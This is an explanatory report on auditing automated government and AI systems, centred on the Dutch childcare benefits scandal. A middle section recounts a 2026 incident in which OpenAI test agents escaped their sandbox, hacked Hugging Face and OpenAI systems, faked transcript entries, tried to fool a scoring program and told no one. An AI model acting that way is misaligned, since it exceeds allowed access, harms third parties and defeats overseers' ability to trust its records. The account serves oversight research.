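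In the early 2010s a criminal group brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and collected benefits in their names. In 2013 the tax office set up a team to find the organisers of such schemes, and the team mostly looked at childcare agencies. When the team suspected an agency, the parents who used it could become suspects too. In the best-known case, in 2014, the tax office stopped the benefits of several hundred parents who used one childminding agency in Eindhoven.

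Officials also searched for people by nationality. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag* (2020), a report by the Dutch data protection regulator, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes two such searches. The first began when the tax office found false deductions for charitable gifts in the tax returns of 120 to 150 people. The returns came from one internet address, which investigators linked to a Ghanaian institution in Amsterdam. Toeslagen then retrieved the details of all 6,047 people with Ghanaian nationality who had applied for childcare benefit since the start of 2013.

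Toeslagen's own analysis found no clear link between nationality and misuse, and suggested that location was a more likely explanation. The regulator never learned why a suspicion about at most 150 people had led to a search of 6,047. In the second case, two citizen numbers from an old fraud investigation became active again, and Toeslagen retrieved the details of all 363 Bulgarian applicants from the previous seven months.

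### The risk classification model

Toeslagen began using the risk classification model in 2013. It trained the model on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Training produced a scorecard that gave points for each of several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the family's home and the childcare. The model gave each new application a risk score from 0 to 1, with higher scores for applications that more closely resembled the incorrect ones.

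One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Not being one raised the score, although the director of Toeslagen said it could not produce a high score by itself. The model counted a Dutch citizen with a second passport as Dutch and treated all non-citizens alike. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found that the model did not penalise dual nationality, although press accounts have often said that it did. The fraud investigators did look up second nationalities, which may explain the mistake.

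Toeslagen approved low-scoring applications automatically and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official. An employee told the regulator that officials got the 100 highest-scoring applications, apparently each month, but Toeslagen had told the regulator that officials checked, in principle, every application scoring above 0.8, plus the highest-scoring of the rest.

The official who handled the case could not see which indicators had produced the score, so she had to look for anything that might be wrong with the file. She could withhold the payment and ask the parent for evidence. If the evidence satisfied her, the parent received the benefit and any arrears. According to Amnesty International, she could label the parent a fraudster over even a small mistake. Under the all-or-nothing rule, almost any fault could cost the parent the whole benefit.

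Toeslagen removed the citizenship indicator in October 2018 because, when it retrained the model, the indicator no longer helped predict which applications were incorrect. If it had still helped, Toeslagen might well have kept it.

### The blacklist

The tax office also kept a blacklist, the Fraude Signalering Voorziening (FSV), which held reports of possible fraud by some 270,000 people. It covered taxpayers in general as well as parents who claimed childcare benefit. Staff could enter a suspicion without proof, and the people on the list did not know about it. The tax office might then check their returns more strictly or refuse them a payment plan.

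The blacklist was a shared file of human suspicions and, unlike the model, calculated nothing. But offices across the country could use computers to consult it and act on it. The tax office switched it off in February 2020, after journalists had reported on it.

### What the regulator and Amnesty concluded

The regulator reported in July 2020 that Toeslagen had broken privacy law in three ways. Toeslagen had kept records of Dutch citizens' second nationalities, used citizenship in the risk model, and used nationality in its fraud investigations. The regulator found the last two practices discriminatory.

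Nationality was relevant to the benefit, because foreigners can claim it only if they live in the Netherlands legally. But the model's indicator did not account for whether a non-citizen was a legal resident. The regulator pointed out that Toeslagen could have used a fairer indicator that treated citizens, registered EU nationals and people with a valid residence permit alike.

The regulator fined the finance minister €2.75 million in December 2021, as Computable reports, and another €3.7 million in April 2022 for the blacklist. In the Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2021), the state secretary repeated that she accepted the conclusions about nationality. The fines moved money from one part of the state to another, so the findings probably mattered more than the amounts.

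Amnesty went further and called the model racial profiling. It argued that the tax office had linked ethnicity with crime, and cited officials who had described families with Caribbean roots as an "Antillean nest". The regulator had found discrimination by nationality, but too little evidence of racial discrimination. The government told Amnesty that considering whether someone was a Dutch citizen did not make nationality a risk factor. This is a weak defence, since citizenship changed people's scores. In May 2022 the government acknowledged that there had been institutional racism at the tax office.

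### How much of the harm came from the model?

Amnesty calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal and does not claim it explains all the harm. The regulator examined the use of nationality but did not estimate how many parents lost money because of it. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (2023), a legal analysis of the model, also stresses that the scandal involved the tax office's whole way of working.

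The dates support this view, since Toeslagen was already reclaiming whole sums before it had the model. A 2026 court case, for example, concerned a mother who faced recoveries for 2007 and for every year from 2011 to 2017.

The model probably also selected too few applications to account for most of the 43,000 recognised victims. If it selected 100 a month from the start of 2013 to the end of 2019, the total was 8,400. Even if each had led to a wrongful recovery from a different parent, that would be only about a fifth of the victims. But the figure of 100 comes from one employee, and the total could be much higher if officials really checked everyone who scored above 0.8.

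The model may also have done harm beyond its own selections, because fraud investigators sometimes looked up parents' scores in cases they were already working on. There may have been a feedback loop like the one with police patrols, if the model flagged more non-citizens for officials to check and Toeslagen then trained it on the mistakes they found. Nobody seems to have measured how strong this effect was.

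The journalist Jesse Frederik, who wrote a book about the scandal, argues that the harsh law caused most of the harm. That seems right for the size of the debts, since if the rule had reclaimed €270, a biased model would still have been unfair but would have ruined few families. But the law doesn't explain why some parents were checked and others weren't. Discrimination played a part in that, and parents with an immigrant background were over-represented among the victims.

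### How the scandal came to light

The scandal came to light through a lawyer's work for affected parents, not through an examination of the model. Eva González Pérez, whose husband ran the Eindhoven agency, took up the cases of parents who had lost their benefits in 2014. She complained to the National Ombudsman, who reported in August 2017 that the tax office had been disproportionately harsh to 232 families. He recommended compensation, but the tax office did not pay it at the time.

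Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at Toeslagen, had already reached a similar conclusion in March 2017. She wrote in a memo that the department had acted wrongly in the Eindhoven case and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and parliament learned of the memo only in 2020.

The data protection regulator also received a tip in April 2017. The informant said that Toeslagen recorded the second nationalities of Dutch parents in spreadsheets, and suspected that it checked foreigners more often. The regulator asked the tax office, which replied in July that it had no data on second nationalities and did not use nationality to select people for extra checks. In May 2018, Toeslagen's main system still listed 1.4 million people with dual nationality.

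From 2018 the journalists Jan Kleinnijenhuis, of the newspaper Trouw, and Pieter Klein, of the broadcaster RTL, published a series of revelations about the tax office. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, kept asking ministers about the cases. When a minister gave an evasive answer, the journalists investigated it, and the politicians used their findings to ask further questions.

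In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice") that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax office. The cabinet resigned the next month. In February 2024 a second, broader inquiry into Dutch fraud policy found in *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law") that government, parliament and the courts had all failed to protect people, and warned that it could happen again.

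Tips, a lawyer, reporters and stubborn politicians therefore did most to expose the scandal, as one would expect from the fraud surveys. It still took years to emerge. Like Colleen Taylor in the Robodebt case, Palmen had raised the problem only inside her own organisation.

### The blacked-out files

Parents who appealed had to prove they were entitled to the benefit, but the tax office often would not tell them what was wrong with their claim. If the mother with the €300 shortfall doesn't know that this is the problem, she might send the contract, the invoices and the record of her child's hours, and still lose because none of them shows the missing payment.

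The tax office also left documents out of the files it gave to parents and the courts. A judge with an incomplete file could not see, for instance, that the case had begun with suspicions about the childcare agency rather than the mother, and might see only a parent who had failed to provide evidence.

In December 2019, parents in the Eindhoven case received copies of their files with many pages blacked out. The files had become a symbol of the scandal by the time the responsible state secretary, Menno Snel, resigned later that month. The records existed, but the parents couldn't read them, and better record-keeping would not have solved this because the tax office decided what to hand over.

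### What the model's records could show

Amnesty calls the model a black box, and it was one for parents and for the officials who handled their cases. It was much less opaque to the regulator, which obtained eight scorecards from the period between March 2016 and April 2019. The citizenship indicator had its own line on the scorecard, so nobody needed to interpret millions of numbers to find it.

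The May 2018 scorecard put citizens and non-citizens nine points apart on this line. The regulator's report prints only that line, so a reader can't tell whether nine points made much difference to the final score. An auditor with the whole scorecard and the applications could find out with a counterfactual test. Suppose 40 of the 100 highest-scoring applicants in one month are non-citizens. If the auditor rescores everyone as a citizen and 15 of the 40 drop out of the top 100, she knows officials checked those 15 families because of their citizenship.

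When Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection regulator, examined the fraud investigators' work, it found a form from July 2013 that ordered monthly lists of applicants by nationality. An employee had deleted the results, citing privacy law, and only one list survived, in another employee's own files. The regulator could not establish whether the searches had taken place every month, when they had stopped, or what anyone had done with the results.

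The investigators also had no fixed policy for handling suspicious cases. They relied mainly on experience and did not take minutes of their meetings until 2018. The tax office said it had not investigated the 6,047 Ghanaian applicants any further, but the regulator could not confirm this.

The model therefore left better evidence of discrimination than the people did, but its records also had gaps. Toeslagen said it had used the citizenship indicator since 2013, but it had not documented the model's training before March 2016, and the regulator could verify the indicator's use only from that month on.

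For the model's first four years, no outside body with power over the tax office seems to have asked how it chose people. When the regulator asked in 2017, it got a false answer. In April 2019 its staff went to Toeslagen's offices, questioned employees, demanded documents and inspected the systems. That month the director admitted that the 2017 answer had been incorrect. The regulator could have settled the matter in an afternoon with the scorecards, but it took two years to get from the first tip to the visit and more than a year after that to publish its report.

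Even a perfect audit of the risk model would have missed the largest problem, which was that Toeslagen reclaimed large sums over small shortfalls. It could have removed citizenship from the model in 2013 and still reclaimed €13,500 over a missing €300. An auditor would have found the problem only by tracing cases from the risk score to the resulting debt, and then questioning a reading of the law that the highest court had accepted.

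### Compensation and reform in 2026

Sandra Palmen, who wrote the 2017 memo, is now the state secretary in charge of compensation. Recognised parents get back the benefits the tax office wrongly reclaimed. Each receives at least €30,000 including damages, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). By February the government had completed its main assessment of every recognised parent, though about 7,400 had objected to the result.

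Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim further damages. By March about 19,000 had applied and 3,300 had received compensation. Another 9,000 were waiting for a committee that works out each person's actual losses. At its current speed the committee would have needed 15 more years, so the government asked these parents to choose one of two faster routes, which use standard amounts.

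Four in five parents prefer the slower of these routes, which is run by the foundation Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel and lets them tell their story in person. Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* reports that the foundation completes about 300 cases a month. It needs to complete at least 675 a month to make every eligible parent an offer by the end of 2027. From October 2026 to the end of 2027, the current pace would produce about 4,500 offers, and the faster pace about 10,000. *De opnieuw opgelopen vertraging bij de hersteloperatie toeslagen* (Moinat, 2026), a member of parliament's questions to Palmen, cites a wait of 180 days before the foundation takes up a claim.

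In October, the government sent parliament a bill setting out the steps and deadlines for the support that parents get from their municipalities. Parents living abroad would get the same conditions as those in the Netherlands (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*).

Children may have their own claims. On 25 November a court in The Hague held the state liable to three children whose mother had already received €197,092, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. The court said officials should have foreseen the harm to the whole family. It also called the case exceptional, so other children will not automatically win.

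Amnesty had asked for a public register of government algorithms, a ban on using nationality to predict fraud, and mandatory human rights assessments. The Netherlands opened a register in 2022, and its Court of Audit has since examined other government algorithms. In May 2026 a commission urged a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, according to a headline on NL Times' *recipients of childcare benefits with dual nationality* page.

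## When AI agents acted without permission in 2026, how were they found out?

Insiders, lawyers and journalists did most to expose Robodebt and the Dutch scandal. The software in those cases recorded no reasoning that people could read later, whereas AI agents write a great deal down. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and left a nearly complete record of their messages to each other during the break-in.

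OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a known weakness in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a computer environment cut off from the internet, and use a specified weakness to retrieve a secret string called a flag. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers use.

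Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and some were probably impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on an internal server that supplied software packages. They also used the server to reach the internet, and about 700 of them eventually joined the attack.

The table compares the breach with two related incidents inside OpenAI and with the Australian case mentioned earlier, in which an OpenAI agent got into infrastructure behind a government agency's statistics portal. The dates in the first three rows come mainly from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

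| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first, and how | When OpenAI knew | When the victim heard from OpenAI | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents take control of OpenAI's package server | 26 June | OpenAI, from an alert on 27 June and an outage that led staff to the takeover on 5 July | 5 July | OpenAI was the victim | 9 days |
| Agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, from its own security data | 20 July | 20 July | 9 days |
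| Agents take over parts of OpenAI's cloud systems | 19 July | OpenAI, from an alert about unusual account activity | 19 July | OpenAI was the victim | Hours |
| An agent gets into the Australian portal's infrastructure | June | The agency learned of it from OpenAI | By September | September | 2 to 4 months |

### Two months of warnings

On 12 May, an agent posted the first message on the server, asking whether anyone had a file that was missing from its task. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through the server. An internal team noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access around that time.

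On 27 June a monitoring tool flagged agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised there was no need to stop the test.

The agents sent so much traffic that the server failed on 4 July. The next day, staff found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The staff took it offline, and OpenAI built a replacement without the flaw the agents had used. Tests resumed on 7 July. Early on 8 July agents were on the internet again, and later that day they set up a new message board.

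OpenAI's staff repaired the server 54 days after the first message. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response didn't know about the message board at that point or realise how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

OpenAI's own staff found the fault in the server, so an auditor checking it in June would have had little trouble finding it too. But the staff treated it as a broken server, and the agents kept looking for ways out. Like Colleen Taylor's emails about Robodebt, the alert of 27 June reached people inside the organisation who could have pursued it further.

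### Two companies with half the evidence each

Hugging Face detected the attack itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort through its security data, and several signals together pointed to a break-in. It cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first extracted data from its servers.

The company then had its own AI agents read a log of more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, and they rebuilt the sequence of events in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the log because it was full of attack commands, so the company switched to GLM-5.2, a model with public weights that it could run on its own machines. An auditor who relies on a commercial model could run into the same problem when an investigation is urgent.

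*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a later, fuller account by Hugging Face. By then, the company had recovered records of about 17,600 actions, many of them from logs the attackers had left on an outside system.

Hugging Face learned from these records what the attackers had done, but not whose they were. When the company announced the breach on 16 July, it said it didn't know which model was responsible, and it reported the matter to the police. The next day OpenAI got in touch as a worried customer, wanting to know whether the breach had affected its data.

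On 19 July an OpenAI monitoring tool raised an alert about a different set of agents, which were attacking the company's own systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its investigators had found the outside account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI disclosed the incident publicly on 21 July, five days after Hugging Face did, as The Record reported in *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

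Hugging Face had the server's name, so it might eventually have traced the attack to OpenAI. But until OpenAI called, Hugging Face couldn't tell whether the attack was criminal or a test that had gone wrong.

The alert of 19 July came quickly, at 12:03, but staff didn't begin to shut the tests down until 17:37. By 14:43 agents were reading 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from OpenAI's systems.

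### How to read the record of 1,200 agents

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and how far they trust them.

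Their two main sources were a copy of the message board, with about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and roughly 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and chain of thought. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so nobody could read them all.

The researchers therefore gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which used about $400,000 in computing credits that OpenAI provided free. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. They also made mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

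More subtly, the readers tended to adopt the agents' point of view. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, and labelled it "Temporary CI network diagnostics; do not merge". The summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of it lying, but say they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose. A model from another developer would have been safer, for the same reason that a monitor shouldn't use the same model as the agent it watches.

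Human readers also misunderstood the message board. The researchers first thought "PHASEONE", which appeared all over it, was a stage in a project. On their third visit they learned that it was part of an agent's name.

The researchers' record was incomplete. They picked 100 messages at random and searched their transcripts for the action that wrote each one. From this, they estimated that the transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. But many transcripts had pieces missing, often because an agent's environment had reset itself, so the researchers believe they had only a little over 90 per cent of what those agents did there. The transcripts also didn't show when each action happened, so the researchers estimated the times and checked their method against 20 that OpenAI had looked up.

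They couldn't replay anything, or test what an agent would do with the same task but no message board, because OpenAI had understandably locked away the research model after the incident.

Even so, they could follow the attack almost hour by hour. An agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 started the main board late on 8 July to ask for help with an impossible task. Within three hours, 53 agents were using it. The main organiser was another agent with a similar name, the same task and more time to run. While active, it handed out about a tenth of all assignments. On 10 July, agent 38148c found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet, and the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. More than 90 per cent of the agents then active on the board soon joined in.

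After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically, which made those messages easier to attribute. They had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July. Once the researchers had the fuller set of transcripts, they could trace almost any message to its author, whether or not it was signed.

### Entries that were false

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7 per cent, contain results that an agent faked. In one, the agent appears to run a command that should print "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST" because the agent had arranged for a different command to run instead.

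All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. More careful ones would have been harder to spot, and Wijk and colleagues accept that they may have missed some. They think extensive forgery is unlikely, because they would have expected to see intermediate steps between these crude tests and forgery that left no trace. That seems reasonable, although the agents had only had a few days to practise.

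OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate these records affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the fakes in the transcripts it gave the researchers. The two statements may refer to different logs, or OpenAI may mean that a monitor could still see the evidence of tampering.

The copy of the message board carries a similar risk. OpenAI made it on 20 July, a day after agents had regained administrator access to the server, so the agents could have deleted or changed messages before then. The researchers saw agents try to delete messages but never saw an attempt succeed.

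The forgeries are probably the most worrying part of the case for an ordinary auditor. A log is good evidence partly because the person it describes didn't write it, but these agents found a way to influence what was logged about them. A hash chain would have preserved the false entries.

### What were the agents after?

All the investigators agree that the agents were trying to pass their test, but they disagree about what the agents were looking for at Hugging Face.

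In the account Schneier quotes, Hugging Face believes the agents wanted to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also says they were looking for solutions, but Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

By their account, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task within hours of setting up the board, so they already had the answers. But they had concluded from the ExploitGym paper that a second program would read their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the specified weakness. So they looked for ways to fool that program, and hoped to learn how it worked from data at Hugging Face.

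Hundreds of agents broke into another company, apparently to get around an audit that, as far as the researchers could tell, OpenAI was not running. The agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had calculated.

To test the explanation, the researchers had their AI readers classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in the scoring program and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Asked to choose one main motive for each agent, the readers chose the scoring program for about 60 per cent and solutions or transcripts for about 30 per cent. The researchers didn't have time to check the labels closely, and they say the two motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want another's transcript to see how it had been scored.

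Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions, and a search for solutions looks much like a search for scoring code. The researchers had the agents' chains of thought, which makes their account more convincing. But a chain of thought may leave out what influenced the agent. Many agents also seem to have had no clear plan and to have joined because other agents had joined.

The disagreement affects how to prevent a repeat. Moving the answers somewhere safer might work if the agents were looking for solutions, but removing the impossible tasks might do more good if they were trying to fool a scoring program. OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board were among those that no model had solved.

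Guessing from human motives would not have helped much. People who conspire to cheat in an exam rarely volunteer to fail it, but some agents agreed to experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. One promised to take part because it "should obey collective", then hesitated to give up its remaining time, and seems to have agreed again after another agent pressed it to keep its promise.

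Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things", according to Fortune (2026). But many of the agents recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." Investigators would rarely find an email like that from a human suspect.

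### Not one of them told anybody

The researchers searched all their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human to the hacking or cheating. They found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. One reasoned that reporting wasn't its task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one.

If each of the 1,200 agents had independently had a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting, the chance of at least one report would have been 1 − 0.995<sup>1,200</sup>, or 99.8 per cent. So either each agent's chance was far lower than 0.5 per cent, or the agents' choices were closely linked, as one would expect from copies of two models reading the same message board.

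A few agents showed some restraint. One refused to join the attack because it looked malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data, saying this would be manipulation. The agent that had proposed the plan complied, but it had asked the message board for permission rather than a person.

This was a security test with safeguards turned off, and most of the agents ran on a model trained to be unusually persistent. Agents in an office might behave better, especially if they had a way to report problems. Still, the incident gives no reason to hope that agents will supply the tips that now come mostly from employees.

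### Is this a success for auditing?

An optimist can point out that no human conspiracy of 700 members has left such a detailed record. After nearly a year, the Robodebt inquiry couldn't establish whether the head of Human Services had heard the results of the pilots. By contrast, three researchers with six days on site could identify which agent had started the message board, which had found the stolen credentials, and what each had written just beforehand.

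The agents also made little effort to hide their reasoning. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but generally didn't alter their chains of thought, where OpenAI says they were very open about their attempts to deceive. Future agents may not be as open, given how much harder GPT-6 Astra is to monitor.

A sceptic can reply that the record did not stop the attack. OpenAI was already monitoring the reasoning of the agents that wrote its code, but had paid much less attention to those in research tests. After the incident, it reviewed millions of past runs that it already had on record. It found that agents had increasingly probed systems they weren't supposed to touch during the research model's training, and had sometimes earned rewards for doing so.

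At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at once, including all the main organisers the researchers had identified, and the attack lost most of its force. Nobody has explained why the agents stopped, though the researchers suspect that some outside process ended them. Hugging Face locked out the rest more than a day later, when OpenAI still didn't know about the attack.

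OpenAI says the monitor it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That may well be true, but the company built the monitor after it knew what to look for. OpenAI doesn't say how many false alarms the monitor would have raised, and staff had already dismissed one genuine alarm in June.

Much less is documented about what people did than about what the agents did. OpenAI's report covers the decision to let the test continue on 27 June in one sentence, without identifying who made it, what they had seen or whom they told. Wijk and colleagues couldn't supply these details because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's response to the incident, as well as how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI also set the dates they could examine and could remove any information that wasn't already public. They say they noted any important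 removals. They also admit that they knew while drafting that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in.

So the public can read an agent's reasoning when it joined the attack, but not why a member of staff let the test go on. The staff member's reasons matter more for accountability in Bovens's sense.

Hugging Face also depended on OpenAI, but less than the sceptics suggest, because it detected and ended the intrusion without help. The Australian agency was more dependent, since it learned of the June access months later from the company whose agent was responsible.

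### Nine days against twelve months

OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Hugging Face took about two days. The Australian case took two to four months to discover. All of these were faster than the typical fraud in ACFE's survey, which took 12 months to detect.

The comparison makes the agents' overseers look better than they were, because these agents were easier to catch. A fraudster usually wants to go unnoticed for years, whereas these agents were trying to pass a test within days and generated enough traffic to crash a server. Most of them were also hiding from a scoring program rather than from people.

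The sample is also tiny, and it includes only incidents that someone discovered and chose to make public. ACFE's figures leave out undetected frauds too, but they cover thousands of cases. An incident that began in June 2026 and came to light the same year can't have gone unnoticed for 12 months, and any from that June that won't be discovered until 2028 are missing from the table.

Speed matters more than any of this. Suppose a clerk steals $104,000, the median loss in ACFE's cases, at a steady rate over a year. An employer who notices after nine days has lost about $2,600. The agents gained administrator powers over several of Hugging Face's systems less than 13 hours after running their first commands on one of its servers. OpenAI found out nine days after the break-in began, too late to interrupt it.

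## Who is able to audit AI systems, and what follows from a finding?

Suppose the benefits office keeps perfect logs and a copy of every model it has used. Unless a law, a contract or a court order requires access, the office decides whether outsiders can examine them, including journalists and claimants who have lost their benefits. The same is true of the companies that build the most advanced models. Brundage and colleagues note that outsiders' access to these models is at the developer's discretion and is often limited to black-box access.

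The ombudsman has more power than a journalist, but what she can conclude still depends on what she gets to see.

| Access | What she can find out | What she still can't tell |
|---|---|---|
| Published documents | Whether the stated rule is lawful | Whether the software follows it |
| Black-box access | How the system decides the claims she submits | What happened to real claimants, and why |
| White-box access | Which internal patterns affect decisions, and what the system might do in rare cases | What the designers knew, and how staff use the results |
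| Logs | What the system did with real claims | What it would do with other claims |
| Training data, code and internal test results | Where a fault came from, and whether the office already knew | Which claimants it harmed |

Casper and colleagues (2024) describe two ways black-box access can mislead an auditor. An office that knows which claims she will submit can correct the system's answers to those claims without fixing the fault. She also can't test the parts of a system separately. If the office filters a biased model's output, she sees only what gets through and won't know how much depends on the filter.

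White-box access lets an auditor search for failures instead of guessing at them. She can calculate how a small change to each part of the input would affect the output, and use that to work towards an input that the system gets wrong. She can also train a copy of the model further, which sometimes brings out harmful abilities that its normal answers don't show.

Companies object that outsiders with this much access could steal a model. Casper and colleagues suggest de facto white-box access, in which auditors can run any test on the model but can't copy its weights. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) proposes three levels of access for outside evaluators. It suggests the highest level, white-box access with comprehensive information, for cases such as a model far more capable than earlier ones.

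### Is more access always better?

An auditor also needs enough test cases and computing power. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how far access, test cases and computing power can substitute for one another. The paper simulates audits in which a small neural network plays the auditor, varying the network's size, the number of answers it can collect and how many of the audited model's internal layers it can see.

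The first task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups on average. Collecting more answers usually helped much more than seeing inside the model. That makes sense, because an auditor with enough answers can calculate the difference from them.

In the second task, a dishonest developer sometimes gave the auditor the model's response to a different question from the one she had asked. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, no matter how many she collected. Her results improved when she could see the model's internal layers, which are harder to fake.

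The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Goyal and colleagues scored the auditor by the chance that she would rate a random lie as more suspicious than a random honest reply, so guessing scores 0.5. With 3,000 transcripts and no view of the model's internals, she scored 0.90. With access to one internal layer, she scored 0.92 using 100 transcripts and 0.98 using 3,000. But an auditor with full access scored 0.99 on the kind of lie she had trained on and averaged only 0.67 on other kinds.

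These auditors were small programs, and the first two tasks used tiny models, so the numbers won't carry over directly to a real audit. Still, the results suggest that the ombudsman could reasonably accept more test claims in place of white-box access if she suspects discrimination, but not if she suspects the office of doctoring its answers.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit has a legal right to information from the ministries it examines, so it doesn't have to bargain for access. After the childcare benefits scandal, it examined the algorithms that Dutch agencies were still using. In 2021 it drew up a list of basic requirements for algorithms because the government had none. Its report *Understanding algorithms* (2021) also concluded that the government's use of algorithms centred on its own interests rather than those of citizens.

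The Netherlands Court of Audit then tested nine of them and published the results in *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022). Three passed, including a program that matches traffic fines to number plates and one that decides whether people are medically fit to drive. The police had not checked for bias in a system that predicts where crime will happen. The office responsible for identity data couldn't verify for itself that its software judged passport photographs correctly, because it had outsourced the software's development and management. Six of the nine organisations didn't know which of their staff had access to the algorithm and its data.

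The last of these faults has nothing to do with machine learning, and an auditor could find the same fault in a payroll system. The Court chose the nine algorithms after a risk analysis, so the results don't show that two thirds of all Dutch government algorithms would fail.

The minister responsible for digital government promised immediate action, but the Court called the responses of the police and the migration service "particularly worrying". The Court cannot order the police to test for bias.

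Two years later, the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations, which reported 433 AI systems. *Focus on AI in central government* (2024) found that the organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of them. Only 5 per cent, about 22 systems, were in the public register that the government had opened after the scandal, though many of the rest were experiments.

### Rotterdam gives journalists its model

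The city of Rotterdam gave outsiders far more access. From 2017 to 2021, it used a model built by the consultancy Accenture to choose which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. Reporters from the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the magazine *WIRED* obtained the model and its training data, and published their findings in March 2023 as *Inside the Suspicion Machine*. They had asked authorities in several European countries for similar material, but most refused.

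The model was trained on 12,707 past investigations and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, sex, children and command of Dutch. Some of this information came from caseworkers' impressions, including comments on a person's appearance. The reporters ran counterfactual tests on invented recipients and found that being a woman, having children or speaking Dutch poorly tended to raise the score. They also concluded that the training data were too poor for the model to predict fraud well.

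An auditor with black-box access could have found the differences between groups, but would have needed the training data to learn that the model relied on small and unrepresentative samples of some groups.

The reporters had no power to change anything, but Rotterdam had already stopped using the model before they published, after criticism from its own audit office. The city deserves some credit for its openness, but it got worse publicity than cities that refused the reporters' requests. Other officials may have learned from this to refuse as well.

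### New York orders audits

The law can require employers to commission audits, so that auditing doesn't depend on a company's openness. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law on software that plays a substantial part in hiring or promotion. An employer may use such software only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates that it uses the software.

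The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group:

*impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ highest selection rate of any group*

If the software selects 40 per cent of men and 28 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. But the New York law sets no minimum, so an employer with a ratio of 0.7 can publish it and keep using the software, subject to ordinary discrimination law. The audit covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so it would miss software that rejects older people.

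For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for the required documents. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, since some probably used no automated hiring software and others may have decided that theirs didn't play a large enough part in hiring for the law to apply. An outsider can't tell these employers from ones that broke the law, which explains the paper's title.

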